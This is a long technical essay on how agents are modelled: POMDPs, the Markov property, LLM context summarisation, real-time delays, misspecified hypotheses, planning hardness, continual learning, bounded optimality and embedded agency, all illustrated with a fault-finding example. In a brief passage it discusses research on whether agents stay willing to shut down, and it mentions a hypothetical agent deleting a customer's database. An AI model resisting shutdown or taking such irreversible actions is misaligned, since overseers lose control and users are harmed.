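Suppose the test tool in the fault-finding example caches its first result and returns it every time the agent reruns the test. The agent doesn't know this and still waits for a lead of two before it repairs anything.

Suppose the first report names A, which raises the agent's belief that the fault is in A to 0.8. The second report must also name A, so the correct belief is still 0.8, but the agent computes 0.94. It then repairs A. At the correct belief, the repair yields 4 on average, and the two tests subtract 2. The average return is therefore 2.00, but the agent expected 5.29 from its plan. Repairing A right after the first test would have returned 3.00 on average, so the second test only lowered the return by 1 and made the agent overconfident.

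The problem is the agent's assumption that reports err independently, given the fault's location, not Bayes' rule. With the cache, a second report is right exactly when the first is. An engineer can find this in the logs, since the outcome of each repair shows where the fault was. Even without the outcomes, the logs show that the first two reports always agree, whereas independent reports would agree in only 68% of episodes. If the reports were independent, twelve agreeing pairs in a row would come up less than 1% of the time.

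Some versions of the test would miss the problem. An engineer who takes the lead as the state and asks only whether earlier reports help to predict the next one will find that they don't. With the cache, the lead starts level, moves to one side, and then grows by one with every test, so the present lead already predicts the next report perfectly. The problem is in the connection between the lead and the location of the fault, which this test does not check. It is therefore worth comparing the model's forecasts with the logs as well as checking whether earlier reports improve prediction.

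Adding the cache to the state fixes this. The state now consists of the fault's location and whether the cache is empty, holds "A" or "B". If the cache is empty, a test is right 80% of the time and stores its result there. Otherwise, the test returns what the cache holds. This state is Markov, the belief stays at 0.8 after a repeated report, and the best plan is to test once and repair, which earns 3.00. If the agent can also clear the cache, more testing may be worthwhile again. With a penalty of $c$ for each clearing, the lead-of-two plan earns about $5.29 - 1.94c$, which beats a single test if $c$ is below about 1.18.

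### What a language-model agent's policy sees

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways of training language models. In the older way, the model reads a prompt, writes one response and receives a score. The paper describes this as a single-step MDP, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. The episode then ends, so there is no earlier past that could matter. An agent that uses tools over many steps sees only part of a changing world, so the paper models it as a POMDP whose actions include both plain text and tool commands.

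Researchers mostly agree on modeling the task as a POMDP but differ on what the policy takes as input. In Liu and colleagues' model, introduced earlier with the online shopping example, the policy takes the whole history. Zhang and colleagues write that the agent chooses its action from the current observation. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026), the policy takes the goal and the latest observation. The paper calls the task a POMDP, but its notation makes the next observation depend only on the last observation and the action. Taken literally, this makes the observation a Markov state and the task an MDP.

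That can't be right for all of their tasks. In one, a household robot has to rearrange objects and reads a description of what is near it. Once the robot leaves the kitchen, the description no longer mentions the apples the robot saw there, but those apples still affect what it will see when it goes back.

Part of the disagreement may be about the word "observation". If the harness puts the whole transcript into the prompt at every step, a policy that reads only "the current observation" still reads the whole history. The notation alone doesn't show whether this happens, so anyone relying on such a model should check exactly what text the language model receives.

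Where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn also affects which actions change the environment's state. Zhang and colleagues say that plain text leaves that state unchanged, unlike a command that edits a file. This is true if the transcript is part of the agent. If the agent is only the model, the transcript is part of the environment, and every sentence the model writes changes the state. A message to a user changes what the user knows in either case.

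### Shortening the context

Long transcripts are expensive to process and context windows are finite, so harnesses delete old messages or replace them with summaries. Either step changes what the policy can depend on. The environment is unaffected, but two histories that call for different actions may now give the model the same input.

How much this reduces the reward depends on what was lost. The debugging agent can earn the full 5.29 with a one-line tally of the lead, however many reports the harness has deleted. If it instead repairs after two matching reports in a row, it needs the last two reports and earns 4.86. So a short summary can be better than a longer stretch of recent text.

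Deletion can also do harm that has little to do with the amount of text. Suppose the agent learned from the first message in the session that the test tool caches its results. If the harness drops this message before the second test, the agent treats the repeated report as fresh evidence, and its expected return falls from 3.00 to 2.00.

Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, argue that reading a long history is a modelling choice, not a requirement of reinforcement learning. Their system divides a task into subtasks and keeps a running summary within each one. After every step, the language model updates the summary using the subtask, the last action and the new observation. The policy that picks the next action reads only the subtask, the summary and the latest observation.

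Updating a written summary has the same form as a belief update. Bayes' rule keeps all the relevant information if the model is right, but a written summary isn't guaranteed to, because its author has to guess what will matter later.

Using a language model with 7 billion parameters, the system succeeded on 97% of unfamiliar household tasks in the ALFWorld benchmark, compared with 77% for the best earlier method tested. On unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, it scored 75 against 65. So agents can do well on such tasks without the full transcript. But these results don't show that the summaries are Markov states. They also don't show that the summaries caused the improvement, because Zhen and colleagues also trained the system on expert demonstrations annotated with subtasks and summaries.

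An engineer can test a summary by collecting moments where the summary, the latest observation and the action are the same but the full transcripts differ. If the transcript still helps to predict the next observation or the final reward, the summary has left out useful information. Exact matches are rare in free text, so it may be easier to run the agent on the same tasks with the full transcript and with the summary in its place. But a long transcript can distract the model, so the two scores could be equal even if the summary loses useful information, because the agent also has less to distract it.

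### Weights that change during use

So far we have assumed that the policy is fixed. If developers keep training an agent while it works, it can behave differently on Monday and on Friday in the same context, so the context alone is no longer enough to predict what the whole system will do.

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) deals with this by moving the changing weights into the state. The paper studies whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will still do so in a similar one. Its theorems need a fixed policy, so it splits each environment state into copies, one for each possible combination of weight values. Each transition then leads to both a new environment state and the weights the training update would produce. For $n$ changing parameters, this multiplies the number of states by $16^n$.

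That number is right if each parameter has four bits, and so can take sixteen values. But the paper describes "16bit" neurons, and sixteen-bit values would give $2^{16n}$ copies. The argument works with either number.

If the state includes the network's weights as well as its context, the policy becomes the fixed procedure of running a network with those weights on that context. In principle, this restores the Markov property, so theorems about MDPs apply. For the property to hold exactly, the state must also include anything else that affects the next update, such as stored sessions waiting to be used for training and the running averages that many training algorithms keep.

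In practice, the state space becomes too large to list. Adding ten four-bit parameters to the state turns each original state into about 1.1 trillion states. With 7 billion parameters, that number has more than 8 billion digits. Gunter and colleagues reply that most of these states can never occur, and that one can estimate a language model's chance of shutdown by running it many times in a sandbox. They concede that proving an agent is near-optimal will be extraordinarily hard in all but the most constrained settings.

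The sandbox answer is limited when the weights keep changing, because all the runs made before an update sample states with the old weights. After the update, the agent is in states that no test has visited, and the formalism provides no way to tell whether it will behave similarly there. To rely on the earlier tests, developers need a separate reason to think the update made little difference. Otherwise, they have to test again.

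### Environments that do not wait

In the standard model, the environment changes only when the agent acts. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the "pause-able environment" assumption and cites Ramstedt and Pal's 2019 work on real-time reinforcement learning, where the environment keeps changing while the agent chooses. The assumption holds for a chess program playing without a clock, but not for an agent that deals with markets, users or other programs.

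*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) notes that the assumption suits coding and most computer use, because files and web pages tend to stay as they are while a model reasons, but it can fail even there. Suppose the debugging agent thinks before making a repair, and meanwhile a colleague who is reorganising the program moves the fault to the other module in 10% of cases. The repair is then right 85% of the time instead of 94%, and the expected return falls from 5.29 to 2.65. Although the agent reasons better from the reports, it now does worse than a simple script that tests once and repairs immediately, before anything moves, which has an expected return of 3.00.

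A modeller can handle short, regular delays by adding to the state the actions that haven't taken effect yet. If each action takes effect two steps after the agent chooses it, adding the last two actions makes the state Markov again. *RT-HCP* (2025), a paper on robot control, explains that this works for delays in sending and carrying out commands, when the agent still makes one decision per step. It doesn't work when a decision takes several steps to compute, because the agent then acts less often than the environment changes. The method in *RT-HCP* enlarges the set of actions as well as the state.

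Part of the delay comes from the network itself. *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a network whose layers run in parallel, each working on input from a different moment. If each of the $N$ layers takes time $\delta$, every action is based on an observation that is $N\delta$ old. With twenty layers at 5 milliseconds each, that is a tenth of a second. Shortcuts that let new information skip layers reduce the delay. When each layer was fast enough, they brought performance in many of the paper's environments close to that of a hypothetical agent that computes instantly.

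More hardware can help slow models act on time. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) runs several copies of the decision process with staggered starts, so that one finishes whenever an action is due. The number of copies needed is proportional to the time a decision takes, so a model that takes 2 seconds per decision needs about 20 copies to act every tenth of a second. In simulations of Game Boy games, including Pokémon and Tetris, this allowed models several orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could use. Each action is still based on an old observation, so the method works only to the extent that the agent can predict what happens while it computes.

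Language-model agents face the same problem on a longer timescale, since they may reason for seconds or minutes. *ROAR* (2026), a benchmark based on multiplayer shooting games, advances the game at fixed intervals whether or not the agents have finished thinking. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) lets a model take in new information while it reasons, without extra training. Models could use a correction that arrived while they were solving a problem, but accuracy fell when it came later, sometimes because the model had already answered.

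Sometimes the agent has to wait for the environment instead. *Learning to Wait* (2025) studies agents that start a slow software operation and must decide when to check on it, since checking too early wastes a query and checking too late wastes time. The agents improved with feedback from earlier attempts, although the delays were simulated and left out the irregularities of a real computer cluster. In a model of this task, the state needs to include the time since the operation started, because "still running" means something different after one second than after ten minutes.

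An engineer can test whether delay affects the return by adding a pause before each of the agent's actions and measuring the return again. If a pause as long as the agent's usual thinking time doesn't change the return, the standard model is probably adequate for that task. If the return drops, the agent's own thinking time is probably already reducing it, and the engineer needs to either add a clock to the state or make the agent faster.

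## Keeping beliefs about a world larger than the agent

Even with a good choice of state, the agent has to form beliefs about it. This requires the true environment to be among the hypotheses the agent considers, which is called realisability. It also requires the agent to be able to compute with those hypotheses in the time and memory it has.

An agent that considers more possibilities is more likely to include the true one, but it has to do more computation. If any combination of 30 modules might be faulty, a debugging agent has to keep probabilities for more than a billion hidden states. AIXI covers every computable environment, but no computer can run it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a physical agent's models, by contrast, have to fit inside the environment they describe.

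### A fault in a module the agent never considered

Suppose the fault is in a third module, C, which the agent never considered. The test tool can only name A or B, and since neither is faulty, each report is equally likely to name either one. The agent still waits until one module has been named two more times than the other before it repairs anything.

Half of the pairs of tests agree and end the testing, while the other half leave the modules tied, so the agent runs four tests on average. It then computes a probability of 16/17, about 94%, that the leading module is faulty, and repairs it. The repair is always wrong, so the average return is −4 − 20 = −24, whereas the agent expected 5.29. It would have lost less by guessing without any tests.

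Bayes' rule cannot correct this, because it only multiplies old probabilities and C started at zero. More testing doesn't help either, because with coin-flip reports the lead keeps switching between A and B, with no limit on how large it can get. An agent that never stopped testing would at some point be 99.9% sure of A and later 99.9% sure of B.

High confidence is therefore no evidence that the agent has the right hypotheses, because it reflects only how likely A is relative to B. A better check is whether events that are unlikely under the model keep happening. Once the agent is 94% sure of A, the chance under its model that further testing will ever lower that figure to 6% is only 1 in 16. If the reports are actually coin flips, this reversal is certain to happen eventually.

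An engineer can look for similar signs in the logs. The model predicts that the first two reports will disagree in 32% of sessions, or about 16 in 50, give or take 3. If all the faults are in C, about 25 of the 50 will disagree. But if only one fault in ten is in C, the rate rises from 32% to 34%, too small a change to notice. Failed repairs are a clearer sign in that case because they rise from 6% to 15%.

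### Leaving room for "neither"

An obvious remedy is to add a catch-all hypothesis. Give "neither" a prior probability of 0.1, leave 0.45 each for A and B, and assume that reports are coin flips if neither module is faulty. After the reports A, B, A, B, the probability of "neither" is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5^4}{0.1 \times 0.5^4 + 0.9 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2} \approx 0.21.$$

So the conflicting reports have doubled the probability of "neither". But half of the time, a fault in C produces two matching reports at the start, and in that case the probability falls to 0.076.

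The new hypothesis, that both modules are fine, is also useless to an agent that can only repair A or B. Suppose the agent can also hand the problem to a colleague, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. The best plan is then to wait for a lead of two, as before, but to hand the problem over if the modules are still level after six tests, when the probability of "neither" has reached 0.30.

This helps surprisingly little. When the fault is in C, the average return rises only from −24 to −21, because seven times out of eight the coin flips produce a lead of two before the agent gives up. Averaged over all three hypotheses, the return rises from 2.36 to 2.51. A different kind of observation, such as inspecting the suspect module before repairing it, would help much more.

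A catch-all hypothesis must also predict the evidence, and any prediction about unknown causes is partly a guess. The figure of 0.21 assumes that under an unknown fault, the tool is equally likely to name A or B. But if A calls C, a fault in C might make the tool name A nearly every time. The reports would then agree, and "neither" would lose probability even though it was true.

### How hard planning is

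An agent with the right hypotheses may still be unable to work out what to do. When the agent can see the state, the time needed to find an optimal policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that with hidden states and a finite number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. Most researchers believe such problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

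Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even after unlimited computation in advance, probably no agent can carry out an optimal policy in every case with polynomial time and memory. Very long training is one way of computing in advance, so it doesn't guarantee a small, fast, optimal policy.

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, report that even getting within a fixed margin of the best return is PSPACE-hard, so settling for an approximate answer doesn't avoid the worst cases. For discounted tasks that never end, they note that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy reaches a given expected return. Latha and colleagues confirm that an algorithm can still approximate the best discounted return to any precision. It can cut the calculation off at some point because distant rewards count for little under discounting.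 Without discounting, even approximation is undecidable in general.

All of these results concern the hardest POMDPs of a given size. Golowich and colleagues observe that in one family of hard cases, the agent receives no information about the hidden state at all. They then ask what happens when observations are at least somewhat informative. Let $K$ be the table of observation probabilities for each state. Their condition is that for any two beliefs $p$ and $q$,

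$$\|Kp - Kq\|_1 \ge \gamma\,\|p - q\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences and $\gamma$ is a constant above zero (not the discount factor). In words, beliefs that are far apart must predict clearly different observations. In the original fault-finding example, $\gamma$ is 0.6.

Under this condition, Golowich and colleagues give an approximate planning algorithm that runs in quasipolynomial time, slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. The agent can forget the distant past because the effect of earlier errors in its belief fades. If it starts from a uniform belief instead of the correct one, the bound on its expected error is multiplied by $1 - \gamma^4$ at each step, a 13% reduction in the example. But a uniform belief gives every state some probability, so this result doesn't cover an agent that initially gives C zero probability.

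Adding module C as a hypothesis also breaks the condition. A fault that is certainly in C gives the same report probabilities as one that is equally likely to be in A or B, so $\gamma$ is zero. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) replace the condition with a weaker one in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*. They require only that some method of guessing the state from a single observation be right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state. In the example, the agent can guess C with probability 4/9 and otherwise guess the module named in the report. It is then right with probability 4/9 wherever the fault is.

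Over ten reports, at least one such guess is right with probability 99.7%. If the agent knew which guess was right, it could start afresh from there and know the current belief exactly. It doesn't know, so the algorithm tracks a probability distribution over how long ago the last correct guess was. The algorithm again takes quasipolynomial time for any fixed $\rho$. Dobson and colleagues also show that a computer can find the best $\rho$ in polynomial time, whereas finding the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard. A modeller can therefore check in advance whether a small POMDP is one of the easier ones.

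If most complexity theorists are right, the hardness results rule out a fast procedure that plans near-optimally in every POMDP. They don't show that any particular AI system will do badly at a given task. The fault-finding example, for instance, is a POMDP that can be solved in three lines of algebra. But anyone who argues that an advanced agent will plan near-optimally in whatever environment it meets has to explain why those environments will be easy to plan in.

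### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which says that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. If they are right, the agent in such problems can't represent the optimal policy, so more data won't make it optimal.

Larger computers may not solve this. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Javed and Sutton's core argument is that the world becomes more complex as computing power grows. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says this is because the world contains many other agents. If an agent doubles in size and the others do too, it has not caught up with its environment. He concludes that the agent has to make severe approximations and should keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

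*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024). On that view, as models get larger, fewer functions can solve all the tasks people give them, so the models converge on a shared picture of reality. If so, an agent trained in a simulator built this way should work in the real world without further learning. In the interview, a host raises self-driving cars, many of which learned mainly in simulation. Javed replies that engineers had to keep finding and fixing the differences between the simulator and the road. He has a fair point that the engineers were doing the learning, but his reply also implies that a simulator can become good enough for a demanding task.

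The hypothesis is only about "many" problems, so one success or failure won't settle it. Researchers can test it for a given agent and task by freezing a copy of the agent, letting the original keep learning, and giving both the same stream of work. If the copy falls behind no matter how late it is frozen, a fixed policy is not enough for that agent on that task.

### Learning without an end point

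Every MDP has at least one optimal policy that never needs to change. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues argue that this has led the field to treat learning as a search that ends once the agent finds a solution. They call this view the second dogma and propose treating learning as adaptation, in which agents keep improving. They leave open how to measure progress without an optimum to compare with.

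They also don't define "adaptation". In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, an account of a talk Abel gave in March 2026, the journal club's organiser, Hadi, calls this the thinnest part of the argument. An agent could adapt in its behaviour or only in its internal representations, and over milliseconds or years. Abel offered four candidate definitions at the talk: having a special learning mechanism, changing behaviour because of experience, reducing uncertainty, and improving at a task. An agent can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. For example, a language model with fixed weights that reads an error message and changes its plan has adapted in its behaviour, but Sutton says in the interview that such systems don't learn because their weights never change.

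Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, go further and reject four foundations of the field:

- The MDP as the formalism. Theorists usually assume that the agent can return to earlier states, which real life doesn't allow. The replacement is a "history process", in which the next observation may depend on everything so far.
- Fixed products of learning, such as an optimal policy. Elelimy and colleagues would study how the agent behaves while it learns.
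- The expected sum of rewards as the measure of success. Estimating it means restarting the environment many times.
- Benchmarks divided into episodes. They want environments with no resets and no obvious Markov state.

They add that an agent too small to represent its world will see it as changing unpredictably, even if the world's rules are fixed. For example, if faults in the missing module, C, come in clusters, an agent that knows only A and B will see a test that works well one week and is worthless the next. The agent would do better to track the test's recent accuracy than to settle on a long-run average.

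Their proposed evaluation is deviation regret. A deviation is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as always using some fixed policy instead. At every step $t$ of the agent's actual history, one compares the discounted reward $G_t$ over the next $H$ steps with and without the change:

$$\rho_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid \text{deviation}, h_{t-1}] - \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid \text{agent}, h_{t-1}]\Big).$$

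A positive value means that the change would have helped in the situations the agent actually faced. An evaluator can estimate it from a single run if the agent gives every action at least some minimum probability, by giving more weight to stretches where the agent happened to act as the deviation would. (The algorithm in the paper subtracts in the opposite order from the definition, so anyone using it should reverse the sign.)

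Elelimy and colleagues tried this on a simulated swimming robot that never resets. They trained it with PPO, a standard algorithm, in ten separate runs of 50 million steps. In every run, the agent learned for a while and then failed by about step 20 million. They then used saved copies of each agent's network as the deviations. After the failure, the best copy almost always earned more reward than the agent, so the network was large enough for a better policy and the agent had lost it during training.

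Oddly, an agent can have zero deviation regret even when it would have done better by never leaving an earlier state. The paper illustrates this with two states. Staying put gives a reward of 2 per step in the better state and 1 in the worse one, while switching gives −10. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent in the worse state should stay there, because staying has a return of 2 and going back has a return of −8. If it stays, its deviation regret is zero, although its return would have been 4 if it had never left the better state. Going back is the better choice only when the discount factor is above 11/12.

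Elelimy and colleagues defend this because they want to know whether an agent copes well with the situation it is in. They accept that deviation regret can't rank two agents that end up in different situations. It is also a poor measure of rare, irreversible mistakes. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database early in a long run. Only comparisons that begin within $H$ steps before the deletion include it, and they have a negligible effect on the average over the whole run. All later comparisons are between ways of coping without the database.

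### An agent simulated inside its environment

Most work on big worlds limits the agent by assumption, for example by capping its memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive the limit from the agent's position inside the environment.

Their environment is a Markov process that can run any computer program and in which each small part changes according to the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. People have built a universal computer in the Game of Life.

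The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite set of cells. The cells $X$ hold its input, $Y$ its output, and $\Theta$ its internal state. One function computes the output from the input and internal state, and another updates the internal state. The agent runs entirely on the environment's own rules.

Let $b^k(\Theta)$ be the outside cells that can affect the internal state within $k$ steps. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, for some $k$,

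$$b^k(\Theta) = X,$$

then the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a POMDP. The condition means that the outside world can reach the internal state only through the input. The POMDP's hidden state is the configuration of the whole environment, so there are infinitely many possible states.

But the agent is finite. With ten binary cells of memory, it has 1,024 internal states, so on a constant input its behaviour must start to repeat within 1,024 steps. The paper also mentions that an automaton has a minimum size, so it can't read arbitrarily small parts of its world, and that the environment may need several steps to simulate one step of the agent. The agent therefore can't observe every detail of its world or keep up with every change.

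An embedded agent can still be modelled as a POMDP with a larger state space, provided that the environment affects the agent only through its observations. That condition fails when something changes the agent by an undeclared path, as when a colleague edits its memory file. A modeller could restore the condition by counting every such edit as an observation, but "observation" would then include damage to the agent's memory, and there would be no reason to expect Bayes' rule to describe how the agent's beliefs change.

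The state space is also infinite, while the algorithms of Golowich and colleagues and of Dobson and colleagues need a finite number of states. Nor does the agent have enough memory for the belief state. With $n$ binary cells of memory, it can't record the exact settings of $n+1$ cells outside it, let alone a probability for each combination. An outside theorist can still use this POMDP to prove things about the agent, but the agent can't solve it by tracking the full belief. It has to rely on the relevant part of the world being small, as in the fault-finding example, where the lead is enough.

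#### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such an agent, which they call interactivity. Let $\mathbb{K}(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. The agent's interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T = \mathbb{K}(\text{future behaviour}) - \mathbb{K}(\text{future behaviour} \mid \text{past behaviour}),$$

where behaviour means the sequence of inputs and outputs. An agent that always does the same thing scores close to zero, because a short program describes its future. An agent that acts at random also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. The paper proves that the highest possible score rises with the agent's capacity.

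No algorithm can compute $\mathbb{K}$ in general, so in practice the agent uses prediction errors. It compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy, and tries to act so that the difference is large. An agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. The goal meets both conditions that *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) sets for a test of continual learning: finite capacity always limits the agent, and the agent never benefits if it stops learning.

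The second result follows almost directly from the definition. If the predictor stops learning, it is identical to its frozen copy and its score is zero. This doesn't show that an agent with some other goal must keep learning. In the original fault-finding example, a fixed rule, waiting for a lead of two, is optimal. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain high interactivity could also learn to maximise reward.

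The experiments have no external environment. The agent sees only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and a linear predictor forecasts its next action. Policies using an ordinary deep network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, soon collapsed into actions with no predictable structure. Deep linear networks, which leave out this nonlinear step, sustained their interactivity by producing a slowly changing wave that the predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. Making the linear network deeper helped a lot, while making it wider helped only a little.

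This is a clean but narrow test of whether a network can keep learning. The predictor was linear for both kinds of policy, which may have favoured the linear policy. The result is also weak evidence about which network would do better at a task that includes an outside world.

### Planning for the worst case

One fix is to plan for a range of models. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines an uncertainty set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. A robust POMDP extends this approach to environments with hidden states. Latha and colleagues prove that a broad class of these models is equivalent to games in which an opponent chooses the probabilities, possibly anew at each step.

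Suppose the agent in the fault-finding example knows only that the test's accuracy is between 60% and 80%. At 60%, the expected return is −3.08 for waiting for a lead of two and −3.00 for repairing after a single report, so the robust agent repairs after one report. If the accuracy is really 80%, its expected return is 3.00, whereas waiting for a lead of two would give 5.29. The agent therefore gives up 2.29 in that case to gain 0.08 in the worst case. If the range extends down to 50%, the robust agent guesses without testing, for an expected return of −5.

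If the agent can hand the problem over for a reward of 0, it does so immediately in both cases. That might be the right choice where mistakes are catastrophic, but such an agent would never fix anything. The result depends heavily on how wide a range the modeller picks.

Robustness doesn't add a missing hypothesis either. An uncertainty set over A and B still leaves out C, so if the fault is in C, every repair is wrong, however accurate the test is. Robustness also doesn't make planning easier. Latha and colleagues show that robust POMDPs are also PSPACE-hard over a finite number of steps and undecidable for long-run average rewards.

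### Doing the best with a limited machine

Bounded optimality changes the standard instead of the model. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed the idea in the 1990s. An agent is bounded optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment. If $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that fit on machine $M$, the standard is

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}_M} J(\ell, M),$$

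where $J$ is the expected return of running program $\ell$ on $M$. Thinking time counts, because a program that takes too long acts too late.

In the fault-finding example, an agent with no memory between tests is bounded optimal if it repairs after one report. If the agent can store one of three values between tests, the bounded optimal program stores the lead. Another program could store the latest report instead and repair after two matching reports in a row, but it would earn less. The machine's limits don't explain that shortfall, as they do for the agent without memory, because the same machine could have stored the lead.

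A theorem by Dong and colleagues (2022) gives this approach some support. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, the theorem shows that a bounded agent using a form of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, falls short of the best unbounded agent by an amount that depends only on the agent's size and the environment's complexity. So a small agent can learn something useful in a complex world without containing a full model of it.

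Bounded optimality is harder to use for predicting behaviour. The observer has to know the machine's limits and the tasks it was built for, and an observer with enough freedom to choose these can make almost any mistake look like the best the machine could do. There is also no reason to assume that training finds the best program. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that finding the best small policy for a finite-horizon POMDP is NP<sup>PP</sup>-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. Finding such a policy can therefore take a great deal of computation, even though running it takes little.

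## Reasoning and choosing when the agent is part of its world

Real agents are part of the world they reason about. Other systems can damage, copy or predict them, and an agent might try to predict its own next decision, since that decision is also an event in the world. This is different from being small, slow or uncertain, because an agent could have all those limits and still be separate from the world it reasons about. AIXI's decision rule shows exactly where the standard model leaves out the agent's place in the world.

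### AIXI's decision rule

At step $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- Each $q$ is a program that stands for one possible environment, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum keeps only the programs that print exactly these observations and rewards when they receive these actions.
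- The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ depends on the program's length $\ell(q)$ in bits. A program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousandth as much, so AIXI favours simple explanations.
- The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step $m$.
- The alternating sums and maxima plan ahead. Each sum averages over what the environment might send back, and each maximum assumes that the agent will then take the best action available.

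Programs that contradict the past drop out of the last sum, which has the same effect as updating by Bayes' rule.

AIXI is dualistic, meaning that the agent and its world are two different kinds of thing. The agent's actions are inputs to $U$, and no program $q$ produces them, so AIXI has no hypothesis about where its own actions come from. Its policy is also fixed. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes it as "not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees a screen and presses buttons but is not in the game.

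In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) discusses a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would never learn to avoid those rooms and would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly.

The same thing can happen in the fault-finding example. Suppose the agent can run a deep test that gives a reward of −1 and always finds the fault. The test overheats the agent's own hardware, so the agent then chooses the wrong repair 30% of the time. AIXI's rule takes the maximum over the next action, so it values this plan at −1 + 10 = 9. The true value is −1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 0. An agent that predicted its own next action from past sessions would account for these errors and go back to the ordinary tests, which are worth 5.29.

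### Four groups of problems

Demski and Garrabrant sort the difficulties of embedded agents into four overlapping groups.

- **Decision theory** is about comparing options when the choice is itself a fact about the world. AIXI can feed different actions into a function and compare the results. An embedded agent takes only one action, and it is unclear what "the result of the other action" refers to.
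- **Embedded world-models** have to fit inside the world they describe, and they can also change it. If a road crew reads a map of the unfinished road and builds so as to prove it wrong, no map can be accurate. An agent may also know every rule of its world without knowing what the rules imply, whereas ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1.
- **Robust delegation** is about an agent that builds a more capable successor, or becomes one by learning. It has to trust the successor without being able to predict exactly what it will do, and the successor has to respect goals that the original agent couldn't state precisely.
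- **Subsystem alignment** means keeping the agent's own parts from working against each other. An agent that builds houses might start a process that cares only about stairs. A powerful search can also produce such a process by accident, as evolution produced humans who want many things besides offspring.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill. It cares only about money and knows its own source code. If it is certain that it won't take the \$5, the usual formula for the expected value of taking the \$5 requires dividing zero by zero.

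An agent that reasons by proof can do worse than that. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the \$5 I get $x$, and if I take the \$10 I get $y$". If it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the \$5. Otherwise it takes the \$10. Such a proof can exist even though the agent gets whichever bill it takes. To see why, let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes the \$5 it gets \$5, and if it takes the \$10 it gets \$0".

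1. Suppose $P$ has a proof. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the \$5.
2. The agent then gets \$5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the \$10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this itself, because it has the source code and can follow steps 1 and 2.
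4. Löb's theorem states that a system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$.
5. So $P$ does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the \$5.

The agent has proved that if it takes the \$10, it gets \$0. The statement is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the \$10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent's choice keeps the statement true.

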